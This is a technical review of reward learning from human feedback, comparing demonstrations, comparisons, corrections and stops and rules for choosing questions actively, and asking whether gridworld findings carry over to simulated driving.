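*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) introduced reward-rational choice, the idea behind using the Boltzmann formula for every type of feedback. The experimenter has to decide which options the person was choosing from and which trajectory each option stands for. This mapping from options to trajectories is called the grounding, ψ. The Boltzmann formula then scores each option by the reward of its trajectory.

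| Feedback type | Options | Trajectory that an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | The trajectory itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the machine at that moment | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Emergency stop | Stop, or do nothing | After a stop, the trajectory so far and then standing still; otherwise, the planned trajectory |

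Their example is a grid with a rug between the start and the goal. If a person prefers a route around the rug to one across it, and both routes end at the goal, the learner can rule out rewards that favour the rug but learns nothing about the goal. If the person demonstrates the route around the rug, the learner can also rule out rewards that make the goal bad, because the person could have gone somewhere else.

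Some of these groundings need changes for driving. A stopped agent in a gridworld stays in its cell, and Jeon and colleagues represent stopping by repeating the agent's last state. A moving car's state includes its speed, so repeating it would hold the car in place while still rewarding it for going fast. The experimenter needs a braking trajectory instead. Bending a car's path smoothly can also produce a sideways slide, which the point-mass car cannot perform because it only moves in the direction it faces.

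The type of feedback that looks best depends partly on how many options each type is assumed to offer. One choice among n options can reduce the learner's uncertainty by at most ln n. Jeon and colleagues give an emergency stop two options, so its limit is 0.69. Ghosal and colleagues count every possible stopping time as an option, so a 25-step trajectory has 26 options and a limit of 3.26. Two papers could therefore rank emergency stops differently even if they use the same model of how people choose.

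Jeon and colleagues also point out that a person's choice of feedback type is itself informative. If a passenger presses the stop button instead of making a small correction, this suggests that a small correction would not have been enough.

### A few answers or a great many

Comparisons start slowly because each one can remove at most ln 2 nats of uncertainty. With 1,000 equally likely candidate rewards, the initial uncertainty is 6.91 nats. Five comparisons can remove at most 3.47 nats, which leaves about 31 candidates. A demonstration can rule out far more at once because it is chosen from many more options.

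Jeon and colleagues compared types of feedback on eight grids of 25 by 25 cells, four for learning and four for measuring regret. The reward put a weight on the red, green and blue in each cell's colour. The simulated person made no mistakes, so each answer eliminated the candidate rewards inconsistent with it. In each of ten rounds, the program picked the question it expected to leave the fewest candidates. The researchers averaged the results over 50 true rewards.

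Demonstrations were very informative at first, but their benefit soon levelled off. Comparisons narrowed the set of candidate reward functions more slowly but eventually narrowed it further. A learner that could ask for either ended with lower regret than one that used only demonstrations, and needed fewer rounds than one that used only comparisons. It typically began with demonstrations and then switched to comparisons.

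The rule for choosing between the two types slightly favoured demonstrations, because it scored a demonstration by the average number of candidates it would leave but a comparison by the worst-case number. A rule that scored both the same way might have switched to comparisons earlier.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, explain why the benefit of more demonstrations levels off. A perfect demonstration shows that one trajectory is at least as good as every other from the same start. A comparison can show which of two bad trajectories is worse, which a demonstration can't. They prove that with unlimited error-free feedback, the rewards that fit every comparison are a strict subset of those that fit every demonstration. The proof assumes that at least one ranking of trajectories doesn't already follow from the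 demonstrations.

In a small gridworld with two features, they also measured how much of the space of possible rewards remained after a limited number of random questions. After five questions of one type, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, the order from smallest to largest region was comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

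Larian and colleagues tested eight budgets from one question to 20, with 100 random samples of each, and demonstrations left the smallest region every time. Comparisons came close from about 15 questions. The paper describes comparisons as overtaking demonstrations as the number of questions grows, but this appears only in the unlimited case. Jeon and colleagues found that comparisons overtook demonstrations within ten rounds, probably because their program chose each comparison for its usefulness.

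A smaller region doesn't always improve behaviour. Apart from ties, any reward that fits perfect demonstrations from every starting state produces the best behaviour on that map. Knowing which of two bad trajectories is worse helps only on a different map, where one of them may be the best available. A driving experiment that trains and tests on the same road could therefore miss the advantage of comparisons, even with unlimited feedback. A better test would include new scenes, such as one where the car must either brake hard or swerve.

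The content of the trajectories can matter as much as the type of feedback. In a second set of gridworlds with lava, Larian and colleagues found that randomly chosen emergency stops led to lower regret than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops came just before the agent entered the lava, which had by far the largest weight in the reward, but two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. The same may be true of crashes in driving, because a comparison gives no information about the weight on crashing if neither trajectory comes near a crash.

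### When the person is unreliable

The experiments above assume a person who never makes a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues varied β in their coloured gridworld, using the same β for every feedback type, and computed the information gain of the best available question of each type. Demonstrations were the most informative type when β was high, but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low.

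The proposed explanation is that a demonstrator has many options that reveal nothing about the reward, and an unreliable demonstrator often picks one of these. A learner that asks for a comparison can leave out the uninformative options.

To see the effect in a small example, suppose there are four candidate rewards: the person likes red tiles, dislikes red tiles, likes blue tiles or dislikes blue tiles. There are 24 routes. One route scores 1 if the person likes red, −1 if they dislike it, and 0 if they only care about blue. Another has the opposite scores, and two more do the same for blue. The other 20 routes score 0 under every reward. In a demonstration, the person chooses among all 24 routes, while in a comparison they choose between the two red routes. The learner can gain at most ln 4 = 1.386 nats.

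| β | Chance that a demonstration is one of the 20 uninformative routes | Information gain from a demonstration | Information gain from a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.045 | 0.164 |
| 2 | 68% | 0.211 | 0.302 |
| 3 | 47% | 0.528 | 0.338 |
| 5 | 12% | 1.153 | 0.346 |

The comparison is also limited because half the time the person cares only about blue and answers at random, so the comparison's information gain can never exceed half of ln 2. With more colours, a comparison would be even more likely to involve one that the person doesn't care about. Ghosal and colleagues built a similar example and found that the balance between feedback types depends on both effects. With only one thing to learn about, comparisons were better at every β.

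The value of β at which demonstrations and comparisons switch places as the more informative type of feedback therefore depends on the environment. On a road, continuous steering gives the driver a huge number of almost equally good trajectories, which should make an unreliable demonstration less informative. A driving reward also tends to have more features than a coloured grid, which should make any one comparison less informative. If a simulator models the driver as making ten Boltzmann choices a second, each choice affects the total reward only slightly, so a β taken from a gridworld would make the steering close to random. A driving experiment could reproduce a crossover, but there is no reason to expect it at the same β.

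A bias can also affect one type of feedback but not another. Ghosal and colleagues note that a person who misjudges how the world responds to actions will give poor demonstrations but can still compare two finished trajectories correctly. For example, a driver who is too optimistic about gaps in traffic may merge badly but still recognise a bad merge on video.

### Choosing the type with the wrong β

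A learner that chooses among feedback types uses β both to predict which question will be most informative and to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated these uses by giving the learner either the correct β or a default β for each one.

In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, and the default was 1 for all three. Using the correct values to choose the question made a large difference, because the default understated how reliable the comparisons were. In another test, the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the default was 10. The learner mostly requested demonstrations with either the true values or the default, so the default still led to reasonable choices. But it greatly overstated how reliable the answers were, so the correct β mattered more for interpreting answers than for choosing questions.

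A third test combined the two problems. Comparisons were the most reliable type of feedback, and the default β was too high for every type. The learner needed the correct β values to choose comparisons, and interpreting the answers with the default β did more harm than in the first test.

These results contradict the common advice that, no matter who gives the feedback, a learner should start with demonstrations and refine with comparisons. When the demonstrator is unreliable, a learner that starts with demonstrations uses its early questions on the less informative type of feedback.

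### Seven people in a gridworld

Ghosal and colleagues also collected feedback from seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person received five reward functions and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. For each reward function, the learner estimated β from the person's feedback on the other four, then tried to infer that reward function.

The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by having the agent keep sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and saw how many steps each trajectory spent on each colour.

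A fitted β gave better results than the default of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for a learner that chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). The difference was not significant for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly and a better β could improve the results only slightly. These p-values are not evidence for the crossover, since they compare a fitted β with the default rather than demonstrations with comparisons.

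The p-values may also be too small, because the tests probably treat the 35 trials as independent, as the paper's error bars do. Everyone also gave all their demonstrations before making any comparisons, so they had more practice with the rewards by the time they compared trajectories.

In driving, demonstrations could be easier to give than comparisons. An experienced driver with a steering wheel may demonstrate well but struggle to compare two animations seen from above. An experimenter should measure β separately for each type of feedback in the simulator and not assume that comparisons are easier.

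### Combining demonstrations and comparisons in driving

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use demonstrations to form a starting belief about the reward and comparisons to refine it. They tested this on simulated tasks, including a driving task called Driver, and in two user studies with a robot arm. They report learning rewards more efficiently with both sources than with either alone. This agrees with Jeon and colleagues' finding that mixing the two types helps in gridworlds, though the method was different.

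The method collects demonstrations passively, without controlling the starting situation. It then asks comparison questions one at a time, choosing each to maximize information gain minus a penalty for things like the time the person needs to answer. It stops when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty.

Bıyık and colleagues present a proof that asking questions after the demonstrations yields at least as much information as asking them before. A demonstration carries the same information whenever it arrives, but the learner can choose better questions once it has seen some driving. The argument works for a single question, but for a series it assumes that picking the most informative next question each time yields the most information overall. This isn't always true, because asking a slightly less informative question now can allow better questions later.

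The theorem is consistent with the crossover that Ghosal and colleagues found. It applies when the learner will receive a fixed set of demonstrations and the only choice is the order of the feedback. Ghosal and colleagues ask which type of feedback to request when each request uses up part of a limited budget. If a driver is unreliable, it may be best to spend the whole budget on comparisons. The method of Bıyık and colleagues takes the demonstrations as given, so it does not involve choosing how to divide the budget.

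Their treatment of demonstrations also differs from exact inference. After demonstrations with total features Φ, the belief in weights ω is

b(ω) ∝ exp(β·ω·Φ)·P(ω)

This shortened formula leaves out the sum over all the other trajectories the driver could have chosen, which is different for each ω. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely, one that values only speed and one that values only distance. The driver chooses between two trajectories that both have a speed score of 5, and picks the one with a distance score of 1 over the one with 0. With β = 1, exact inference raises the belief in the distance reward from 0.5 to 0.59. The shortened formula lowers it to 0.02, because it counts the high speed score as evidence for the speed reward even though both trajectories have the same speed score. A small β or rescaled features would reduce the error. Anyone who uses this method to compare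 feedback types should first check on a gridworld that the shortened formula doesn't change the ranking.

### Six types of feedback in highway-env

Metz and colleagues trained neural reward models on six types of simulated feedback in ten environments. Three are driving tasks from highway-env, six are locomotion tasks in which a simulated body learns to run, hop or swim, and one uses a robot arm.

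| Feedback type | How the program produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on the discounted reward of a segment of driving or movement |
| Comparison | A preference for the segment with more discounted reward, leaving out near ties |
| Demonstration | A segment by a trained expert, treated as better than a random agent's segment |
| Correction | An expert's attempt from the same starting point, treated as better than the original segment |
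| Description | The average reward of a group of similar states and actions |
| Descriptive preference | A preference for whichever of two such groups has the higher average reward |

For each type, they generated 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups. They trained a reward model on this feedback, then used the model to train an agent by reinforcement learning.

With error-free feedback, almost all the reward models across the ten environments learned to predict the feedback well. The prediction error varied more in the driving and robot-arm tasks than in the locomotion tasks. The paper plots the agents' performance but gives no figures for their returns in the three driving tasks, so it is hard to say how much the feedback types differed there. Its finding that the two descriptive types usually did best is about all ten environments, not driving specifically.

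The results for noisy and reduced feedback cover only the locomotion tasks. In the running cheetah simulation, descriptions were the most robust to noise. As noise increased, ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward than demonstrations did, although demonstrations agreed with it less to begin with. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agent, especially with corrections. When Metz and colleagues reduced the amount of feedback, comparisons remained relatively useful, while ratings and descriptions became much less useful.

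These noise results do not test the crossover with β, because the same noise setting does not represent an equally unreliable person for both types of feedback. Metz and colleagues add noise to the rewards that determine a comparison, but to the recorded states and actions of a demonstration. They also use β for the amount of noise, so a high β in their paper means an unreliable person, whereas it usually means a reliable one.

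Discounting also complicates the driving results. Metz and colleagues discount rewards in their ratings and comparisons by the factor they used to train the experts, which is 0.8 for driving and at least 0.98 for locomotion. At 0.8, the first ten steps of a long segment carry 89% of the weight, and a crash after 20 steps counts for about 1% as much as an immediate one. Ratings and comparisons in driving therefore depend mostly on the start of each segment, but the published formulas add up the reward model's predictions without any discount, as if every step counted equally. Descriptions avoid this mismatch because they apply to single moments, so they could do better in driving for a reason unrelated to how informative they are.

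### Whether 10,000 segments can test a claim about five questions

The driving results of Metz and colleagues can't show which type of feedback is best after five questions. After 10,000 segments, a feedback type's early weakness may have disappeared. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need about 28 hours to give that much feedback. The neural network also has many thousands of weights, whereas the gridworld learners had two to four. Five comparisons could narrow down four weights considerably but would teach such a network almost nothing.

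The study does not test Larian and colleagues' proven claim that comparisons teach the most when feedback is unlimited either, although the size of its dataset makes it look closer to that case. The reason is how it handles demonstrations. In the gridworlds, a demonstration is better than every alternative from the same start, so a single one can rule out many rewards. Metz and colleagues pair each demonstration with a random agent's segment, so it becomes one comparison with an easy answer. This removes the main advantage of demonstrations when feedback is scarce, and it may also explain why comparisons did relatively well with little feedback in the locomotion tasks.

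The study does test whether a neural reward model can learn from each type of feedback in driving. The model can, at least with error-free feedback in the driving simulator highway-env, but this result does not replicate either gridworld claim.

These driving experiments also don't test the crossover with β. Ghosal and colleagues used their car simulator only to test the benefit of fitting β, and Metz and colleagues report no driving results with noise. Gridworld results separately support the reversal between few and many answers. The study by Bıyık and colleagues makes it plausible that both types of feedback are useful in driving, but it does not show where one overtakes the other.

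### A direct test on a road

A driving game small enough for exact inference, such as the one with 1,531 states, could test both claims. The experimenter would simulate a driver with the same β for demonstrations and comparisons, and repeat the test at several values of β from 0.1 to 10. At each value, the learner would receive between one and 100 pieces of feedback of one type. Every comparison should come from the same saved set of trajectories, some of which should include crashes.

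To test for the crossover with β, the experimenter should measure how the gap between comparisons and demonstrations changes as β increases. Let G be the information gain from five comparisons minus the gain from five demonstrations, with the difference divided by the initial uncertainty. If the gridworld finding replicates, G will be positive at low β and negative at high β. If demonstrations provide more information at every β tested, the experimenter should try a wider range before calling the result a failure to replicate, because the crossover may lie outside the original one.

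The same runs can show whether comparisons catch up as feedback accumulates. The experimenter should report both regret on new roads and remaining uncertainty, and use both random and chosen questions, since Jeon et al. and Larian et al. differ on this point.

With human drivers, the test should also measure how long each type of feedback takes. A five-second demonstration takes five seconds to give, but comparing two five-second clips shown one after the other takes ten seconds plus the time to decide. The type that teaches the most per question may therefore not teach the most per minute. Half of the participants should start with comparisons and half with demonstrations, so that practice doesn't favour either type.

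Giving participants a reward to follow ensures that their demonstrations and comparisons reflect the same reward. Feedback based on people's own preferences may not, because many people want a car to drive more defensively than they do. Their demonstrations would then teach the learner how they drive, while their comparisons would teach it how they want to be driven. A learner that treats both as evidence of a single reward would learn a compromise between the two, and collecting more feedback would not correct it.

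## Checking whether chosen questions beat random ones

Each comparison gives a learner only a little information, so it can make better use of a person's time by choosing which trajectories to show, which is called active learning. Gridworld experiments generally find that well-chosen questions teach a learner more than random ones, and they also rank the rules for choosing questions. Either finding could fail to carry over to driving even if the other does. Experiments with simulated drivers support the advantage over random questions, but the two main user studies in driving did not include random questions for comparison.

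### How a learner chooses a question

Finding the best sequence of questions in advance is computationally intractable in general, so active learners usually pick one question at a time:

1. The learner represents its belief by a sample of possible weights, for example 100 weight vectors.
2. For each candidate question, it computes the probability of each answer under each sampled weight vector, and combines these probabilities into a score.
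3. It asks the question with the highest score.
4. It updates its belief with Bayes' rule, draws a new sample and returns to step 2.

The two most common scores are volume removal and information gain. Let P(c | Q, θ) be the probability that a person with weights θ gives answer c to question Q, and let p(c) be the average of this probability over the learner's belief. The volume removal score is

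V(Q) = Σ p(c)·(1 − p(c)) = 1 − Σ p(c)²

and the information gain is

I(Q) = H(c | Q) − E[H(c | Q, θ)]

H(c | Q) is the entropy of the predicted answer, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), which measures how unsure the learner is about what the person will say. The second term is the entropy that would remain if the learner knew the person's weights, averaged over the belief. It measures how unsure the person is.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses an extreme case to show how the two scores differ, a question that shows the same trajectory twice. The person can only guess, so each answer has probability one half whatever the reward. The table compares this question with three others, for a learner that initially assigns probability 0.5 to each of two rewards, A and B.

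| Question | P(first) under A | P(first) under B | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical trajectories | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Slightly different | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.500 | 0.111 |
| Clearly different | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| Clearly different, uneven | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.495 | 0.378 |

Volume removal gives the useless question the highest possible score, tied with the best question and above the uneven one, because it measures how much total probability an answer removes before rescaling. An answer to the useless question halves every candidate's probability, so half of the total disappears, but rescaling restores exactly the belief the learner had before.

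The correct formula for implementing volume removal is in the 2019 paper's algorithm. The paper's proof mistakenly averages the squared probabilities instead of squaring the averages, which would give a score near zero to a question that everyone can answer with confidence. The proof's conclusion about identical trajectories is still correct.

No theorem guarantees that choosing questions by information gain or volume removal leads to fast learning. The 2019 paper argued that choosing the most informative question each time comes provably close to the best possible sequence. In their 2020 paper, Bıyık and colleagues say that information gain has no such guarantee. The guarantee would require that a question never becomes more useful as answers come in, but a surprising answer can make the learner less certain and a later question more informative. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but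 it applies to the belief before rescaling, so we can conclude little about learning from it.

### Results in gridworlds

Choosing questions should help most when random questions split the candidate rewards unevenly. With 1,000 equally likely rewards and error-free answers, comparisons that always split the candidates evenly identify the reward in about ten questions. If random questions typically split them 90 to 10, each one yields 0.325 nats of information and the learner needs about 21. If random questions typically split them 70 to 30, the learner needs about 11, so choosing saves only about one question.

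Jeon and colleagues chose questions by volume removal, but they were comparing feedback types, so their results don't isolate the benefit of choosing questions. The flaw in volume removal also could not have appeared in their gridworld, because their simulated person made no mistakes. Without mistakes, the second term of information gain is zero. For questions with two answers, both scores then fall as the split becomes less even, so the two rules rank questions identically. A tie between identical trajectories eliminates no candidates, so volume removal would not select that question here.

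Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) compared chosen questions with random ones in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, ActiveVaR, samples rewards from the learner's belief and computes, for each state, how much the learner's current policy would lose under each reward compared with the best policy. It then asks about the state where the 95th percentile of these losses, known as the value at risk, is highest. Suppose the policy loses 10 points from one state under a tenth of the sampled rewards and nothing under the rest, while from another state it always loses 2. The second state has the higher average loss, but ActiveVaR picks the first.

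The person either names the right action in the chosen state or watches the learner act from there and marks the good and bad parts. In 8 by 8 gridworlds with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the policy's loss faster than random questions when people named actions. It also beat a method that chooses states where the learner is least sure of the right action. In one example, that method produced two questions about a blue feature that the agent could not avoid from those states, while ActiveVaR's second question was about a feature that the agent could avoid.

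With marked trajectories, ActiveVaR only slightly outperformed random questions. Brown and colleagues suspected that their maps had so many informative features that almost any question was useful, so they built a gridworld with sparse rewards and few informative starting states. ActiveVaR's advantage was much larger there. In a similar map, random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. The team designed these maps to favour ActiveVaR, so the benefit can be this large but may not be typical.

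A poor rule for choosing questions can do worse than random choice, but choosing by information gain beat random choice in both gridworld tests in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025). In these tests, the learner chooses a starting state and a simulated person demonstrates a whole trajectory from it. One test used a 6 by 6 grid with unknown penalties for water, mud and lava, and a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. The other used a 7 by 7 grid with a random reward in every cell. In both, information gain left the learner less uncertain and produced a policy that performed better.

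Two simpler rules did less well. One picks the state where the long-run values of the actions are most uncertain. In the 6 by 6 grid it started ahead of random choice but then fell behind, because it kept returning to states whose uncertainty no demonstration could reduce. In the 7 by 7 grid it was never ahead. The other rule picks the starting state from which the person's actions are hardest to predict. In the 6 by 6 grid it chose the jail every time. All five actions there are equally good whatever the reward, so the demonstrations gave no information about the reward. In the 7 by 7 grid it was ahead of random choice at first and then levelled off.

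Asking for a demonstration from the jail is like asking someone to compare two identical trajectories. The action-prediction rule and volume removal both favour questions with unpredictable answers, even when the unpredictability has nothing to do with the reward. Information gain avoids this problem by subtracting the person's own uncertainty. On a road, the same problem could arise when a car is boxed in by stationary traffic, because the driver's steering then reveals no preference.

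Bajgar and colleagues also found that the learner gained more from a whole trajectory than from a single action, but gained more from the same number of actions in separately chosen states than from the whole trajectory. They note that people find it more natural to drive continuously in a simulator than to label unrelated snapshots, so the better choice for driving depends on how long each takes.

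### Chosen and random questions in driving

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* is the best evidence that chosen questions beat random ones in driving, because it reports the comparison in both gridworlds and driving. Its method, IDRL, chooses only questions whose answers could change what the agent does. It samples several plausible reward functions and finds the best policy for each. It then picks the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain and chooses the question that would reveal the most about that difference. If both policies collect the cherry, for example, the learner doesn't need to know what a cherry is worth.

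The gridworlds were 10 by 10, with random walls and two objects of each of ten types. The learner queried either the reward of a single cell or a comparison of two cells. IDRL found good policies with fewer questions than random choice, plain information gain, or an older rule that favours questions likely to change the current policy.

The driving test used Driver, in which the point-mass car shares a three-lane highway with a car that changes lanes. The researchers sampled 200 reward functions, computed a policy for each, and let the learner ask about any pair, giving 19,900 possible questions. Over 30 runs, each with a new true reward, IDRL again reached a better policy with fewer questions than the other methods, including random choice, though its lead over plain information gain was small.

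In a paper that tested both gridworlds and driving, chosen questions beat random ones in both. The paper plots the Driver results without giving numbers, so it is unclear whether the advantage shrank in driving. The answers were simulated, and all 30 rewards applied to the same traffic scene. The result supports IDRL, but it does not show that every sensible rule for choosing questions would beat random choice.

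Two other continuous tasks in the same paper show why that matters. A simulated swimmer or four-legged robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The learner asked for ratings of short clips, and the table shows its regret after 20 questions (lower is better).

| Rule | Swimmer | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.8 ± 0.9 | 15 ± 1 |
| Information gain | 13.3 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 0.5 |
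| IDRL | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 2.2 ± 0.8 |

Choosing questions by plain information gain did no better than choosing them at random, and possibly did worse. It spread them over the whole corridor, including stretches that didn't affect the policy. A long road with many kinds of traffic could cause the same problem, but a single short scene like Driver would not reveal it.

Two further papers include driving but don't measure the benefit of choosing questions. Brown and colleagues ran ActiveVaR in a three-lane highway game with three actions: left, right and stay. They gave the demonstrations themselves with a keyboard and specified no true reward. As the number of initial demonstrations grew, the method selected rarer situations that those demonstrations had not covered. This is sensible behaviour, but without a true reward or a random learner for comparison, the test shows only which states the method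 would ask about, not whether choosing them brings a gain. The abstract lists simulated driving among the tasks where ActiveVaR outperforms standard approaches, but that claim remains untested in driving.

The other paper, *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), assumes that people plan for the worst case over a range of probabilities they consider possible. The learner tries to infer that range by controlling a source of disturbance, such as the car in front, and choosing disturbances likely to expose parts of the range it has not yet explored. Choosing disturbances this way made learning faster and less variable on six randomly generated mathematical systems, with 30 runs of 100 steps each.

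In the CARLA driving simulator, participants followed a car that was set every four seconds to keep its speed, accelerate or brake. Chen and colleagues did not run separate trials with and without active choice, because people change their driving style as they get used to the simulator. They instead checked, after one continuous drive, whether their method would have favoured the manoeuvres that turned out to be informative. The method gave the most informative one, an acceleration, a probability of 0.42, but the fixed schedule had already given acceleration a probability of 0.4, so this is hardly evidence of a benefit. Randomly assigning participants to either chosen or fixed manoeuvres would avoid the problem with repeated drives, but would need more people.

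### Information gain and volume removal in driving

Evidence that information gain beats volume removal is stronger in driving than in gridworlds. In a 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules in Driver and three other tasks. The reward in Driver had four features: lane position, speed, heading and closeness to the other car. The researchers generated 500,000 questions in advance from random controls and used each rule to choose the next question from this set. They repeated the test for 100 random true rewards, with Boltzmann-rational answers, and measured the average cosine similarity between the true weights and the learner's sampled weights.

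Information gain learned faster than volume removal in all four tasks. The result held in Driver when the researchers searched over continuous controls instead of the fixed set. Simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers to information gain's questions, especially early on. The paper compares information gain with random questions only on wrong answers, and information gain led to slightly fewer. It doesn't report how quickly a learner asking random questions learns the reward.

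Adding "about equal" as a third answer helped volume removal considerably. The model gives this answer a probability of

P(equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1)·P(first)·P(second)

where δ is the smallest difference in reward that a person notices. With the researchers' setting of δ = 1, people shown two identical trajectories answer "about equal" 46% of the time and pick each trajectory 27% of the time. The three answers are no longer equally likely, so the volume removal score falls to 0.642, below the maximum of 0.667 for three answers. Information gain still learned faster, but a replication that offers this third answer should expect a smaller gap.

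Fifteen people then answered 30 driving questions each, 15 chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen each question. They rated the information gain questions as easier (p < 0.005) and reported fewer cases where they couldn't tell the trajectories apart (p < 0.05). At the end they compared two drives, one optimised for each learned reward, and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

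The final comparison is the most relevant result, since easy questions are useful only if they lead to a better reward. However, it doesn't show how close either reward was to the person's own. The same people also rated both rules for easiness, but the test treats their ratings as independent samples, so its p-value is only a rough guide.

None of the gridworld experiments above compares information gain with volume removal, so this comparison does not replicate a gridworld result. The mechanism has separate support in both settings, because question-selection rules that ignore the person's own uncertainty wasted questions in the gridworlds of Bajgar and colleagues and in Driver. The IDRL experiments also tested volume removal, which often got stuck.

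Other parts of the ranking look less stable. IDRL's lead over information gain was smaller in Driver than in the gridworlds, but this may be due to the questions rather than the driving task. The gridworld questions concerned single cells, some of which the agent could not reach, whereas every Driver question compared two policies that were each best for some reward. Irrelevant questions were therefore much rarer in Driver, and IDRL's main strength is avoiding them. Maximum regret, a rule that compares policies that do badly under each other's reward, also performed worse in the IDRL experiments than its inventors had reported. The IDRL team could not find out why because the inventors had not released their code.

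These driving results date from 2019 to 2021, and a newer study could change the ranking.

### Asking which feature mattered

A learner can also get more from each question by asking for a reason. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, people choose the better of two drives and then name the feature most responsible for their preference. With seven features there are 14 possible combined answers, so one question can yield up to ln 14 = 2.64 nats, almost four times the limit for a comparison alone. The probability of naming feature f is

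P(f | θ, Q) ∝ exp(β_f · θ_f · |difference in feature f between the two drives|)

The formula as printed uses the signed weight θ_f, so a feature that a driver strongly dislikes, such as closeness to the road edge, would have a negative weight and be among the least likely answers. Replacing θ_f with its absolute value, or defining every feature so that more of it is better, would fix this.

The learner used volume removal to choose from 7,000 questions. In simulations with 20 true rewards and up to 40 questions, adding the feature question led to a more accurate reward and lower regret, with both perfect and noisy answers. Ten people then answered 20 questions of each kind. When they compared the resulting drives in ten new scenes, they preferred the drives learned with feature questions 74% of the time.

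The learner chose its questions in both conditions, so this comparison doesn't show that chosen questions beat random ones. The two conditions also required different amounts of information, since 20 questions with reasons need 40 answers. A fairer test would give both conditions the same amount of time.

In a pilot study for the same paper, the researchers estimated β from a few people's answers to comparisons. They got 1.6 when they asked for comparisons alone and 5.65 when they also asked for the feature. They suggest that their method picked drives that differed in only a few features, which made the comparisons easier. If so, the selection rule affects how reliably people answer. Gridworld experiments with a simulated person usually fix β in advance, so they can't detect this effect.

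A more accurate model of people did not always help. People can skip a feature question when unsure, and in one simulated case allowing this raised the probability of the true weights from 0.012 to 0.016. When the researchers also built skipping into the rule that selected the questions, the probability fell to 0.003. They attribute the drop to an interaction with volume removal. The result comes from a single true reward, but it is a good reason to test the selection rule and the model of the person separately.

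### What changes on a road

A learner can score every possible question in a small gridworld, but on a continuous road it needs a limited set to score. The method for building that set differed across the three driving experiments.

| Paper | How the questions were made | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues, 2019 | Pairs of drives with random controls | 500,000 |
| *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* | Pairs of drives that are best for one of 19 plausible rewards, in 40 scenes | 7,000 |
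| *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* | Pairs of drives that are best for one of 200 sampled rewards | 19,900 |

This set also determines what "random" means. A random pair from the first set is likely to show two erratic drives, whereas a random pair from either of the other two shows drives that someone might want. Random choice is therefore a stronger baseline in those two sets, as it was in the gridworlds with many informative features. Combining one paper's selection rule with another's set of questions could produce a very different advantage over random choice, even on the same road.

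Approximate search can also hide a flaw in a rule for choosing questions. Volume removal had worked well in earlier driving studies, even though a pair of identical trajectories is among its best-scoring questions. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the optimisers usually stopped at a local optimum, which was often a more informative question. A better optimiser could therefore make volume removal perform worse. An exact search in a gridworld with noisy answers would reveal the problem immediately, as long as the candidate questions included identical pairs.

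Information gain also has a weakness, because it identifies hard questions only if the learner's β is roughly right. Suppose one candidate reward favours the first trajectory by 0.2 and the other favours the second by 0.2. If people's true β is 1, they pick the better trajectory 55% of the time, and the expected information gain is 0.005 nats. A learner with β set to 20 predicts that they will be right 98% of the time and calculates a gain of 0.603 nats. It would then ask people to compare almost identical drives, which information gain was supposed to prevent. Fitting β on a few calibration questions, as Ghosal and colleagues did, should reduce this risk.

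Choosing a question takes time too. In a robot-arm study by Bıyık and colleagues (2020), each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the wait. If a person needs ten seconds to answer, a chosen question with that delay has to provide 5.5 times as much information as a random one to be worth the wait. Generating questions in advance avoids most of the delay, which is a practical reason to accept a limited set of questions.

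### Adding the missing comparison

A single experiment with simulated drivers could test whether chosen questions beat random ones and how the selection rules rank. Random choice, volume removal, information gain and IDRL would each select from the same pool of questions, first in the 1,531-state driving game and then with the point-mass car. The experiment should use one set of random drives and one set of drives that are each best for some reward. It should report regret on new roads after 5, 10, 20 and 40 questions, since a rule that does better at first can do worse later.

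Every rule for choosing questions also needs to start from the same belief. In Driver, Bıyık and colleagues found in 2020 that a learner given one demonstration needed only 10 questions to reach the accuracy that otherwise took 30. Differences in the initial data could easily affect the results more than the choice between two rules.

To make this comparison with human drivers, the 2019 user study needs only one major change, replacing the volume removal questions with random ones. Each person would answer 15 questions of each kind in mixed order, and the program would keep a separate belief about the reward for each kind. If participants follow a reward shown on the screen, the experimenter can compute the regret of both learned rewards for every person. With 15 participants and no ties, at least 12 would have to get a better reward from the chosen questions for a two-sided sign test to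 show an advantage at the 5% level, so detecting a modest advantage would take a larger group.

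## Checking whether behaviour can pin down the reward

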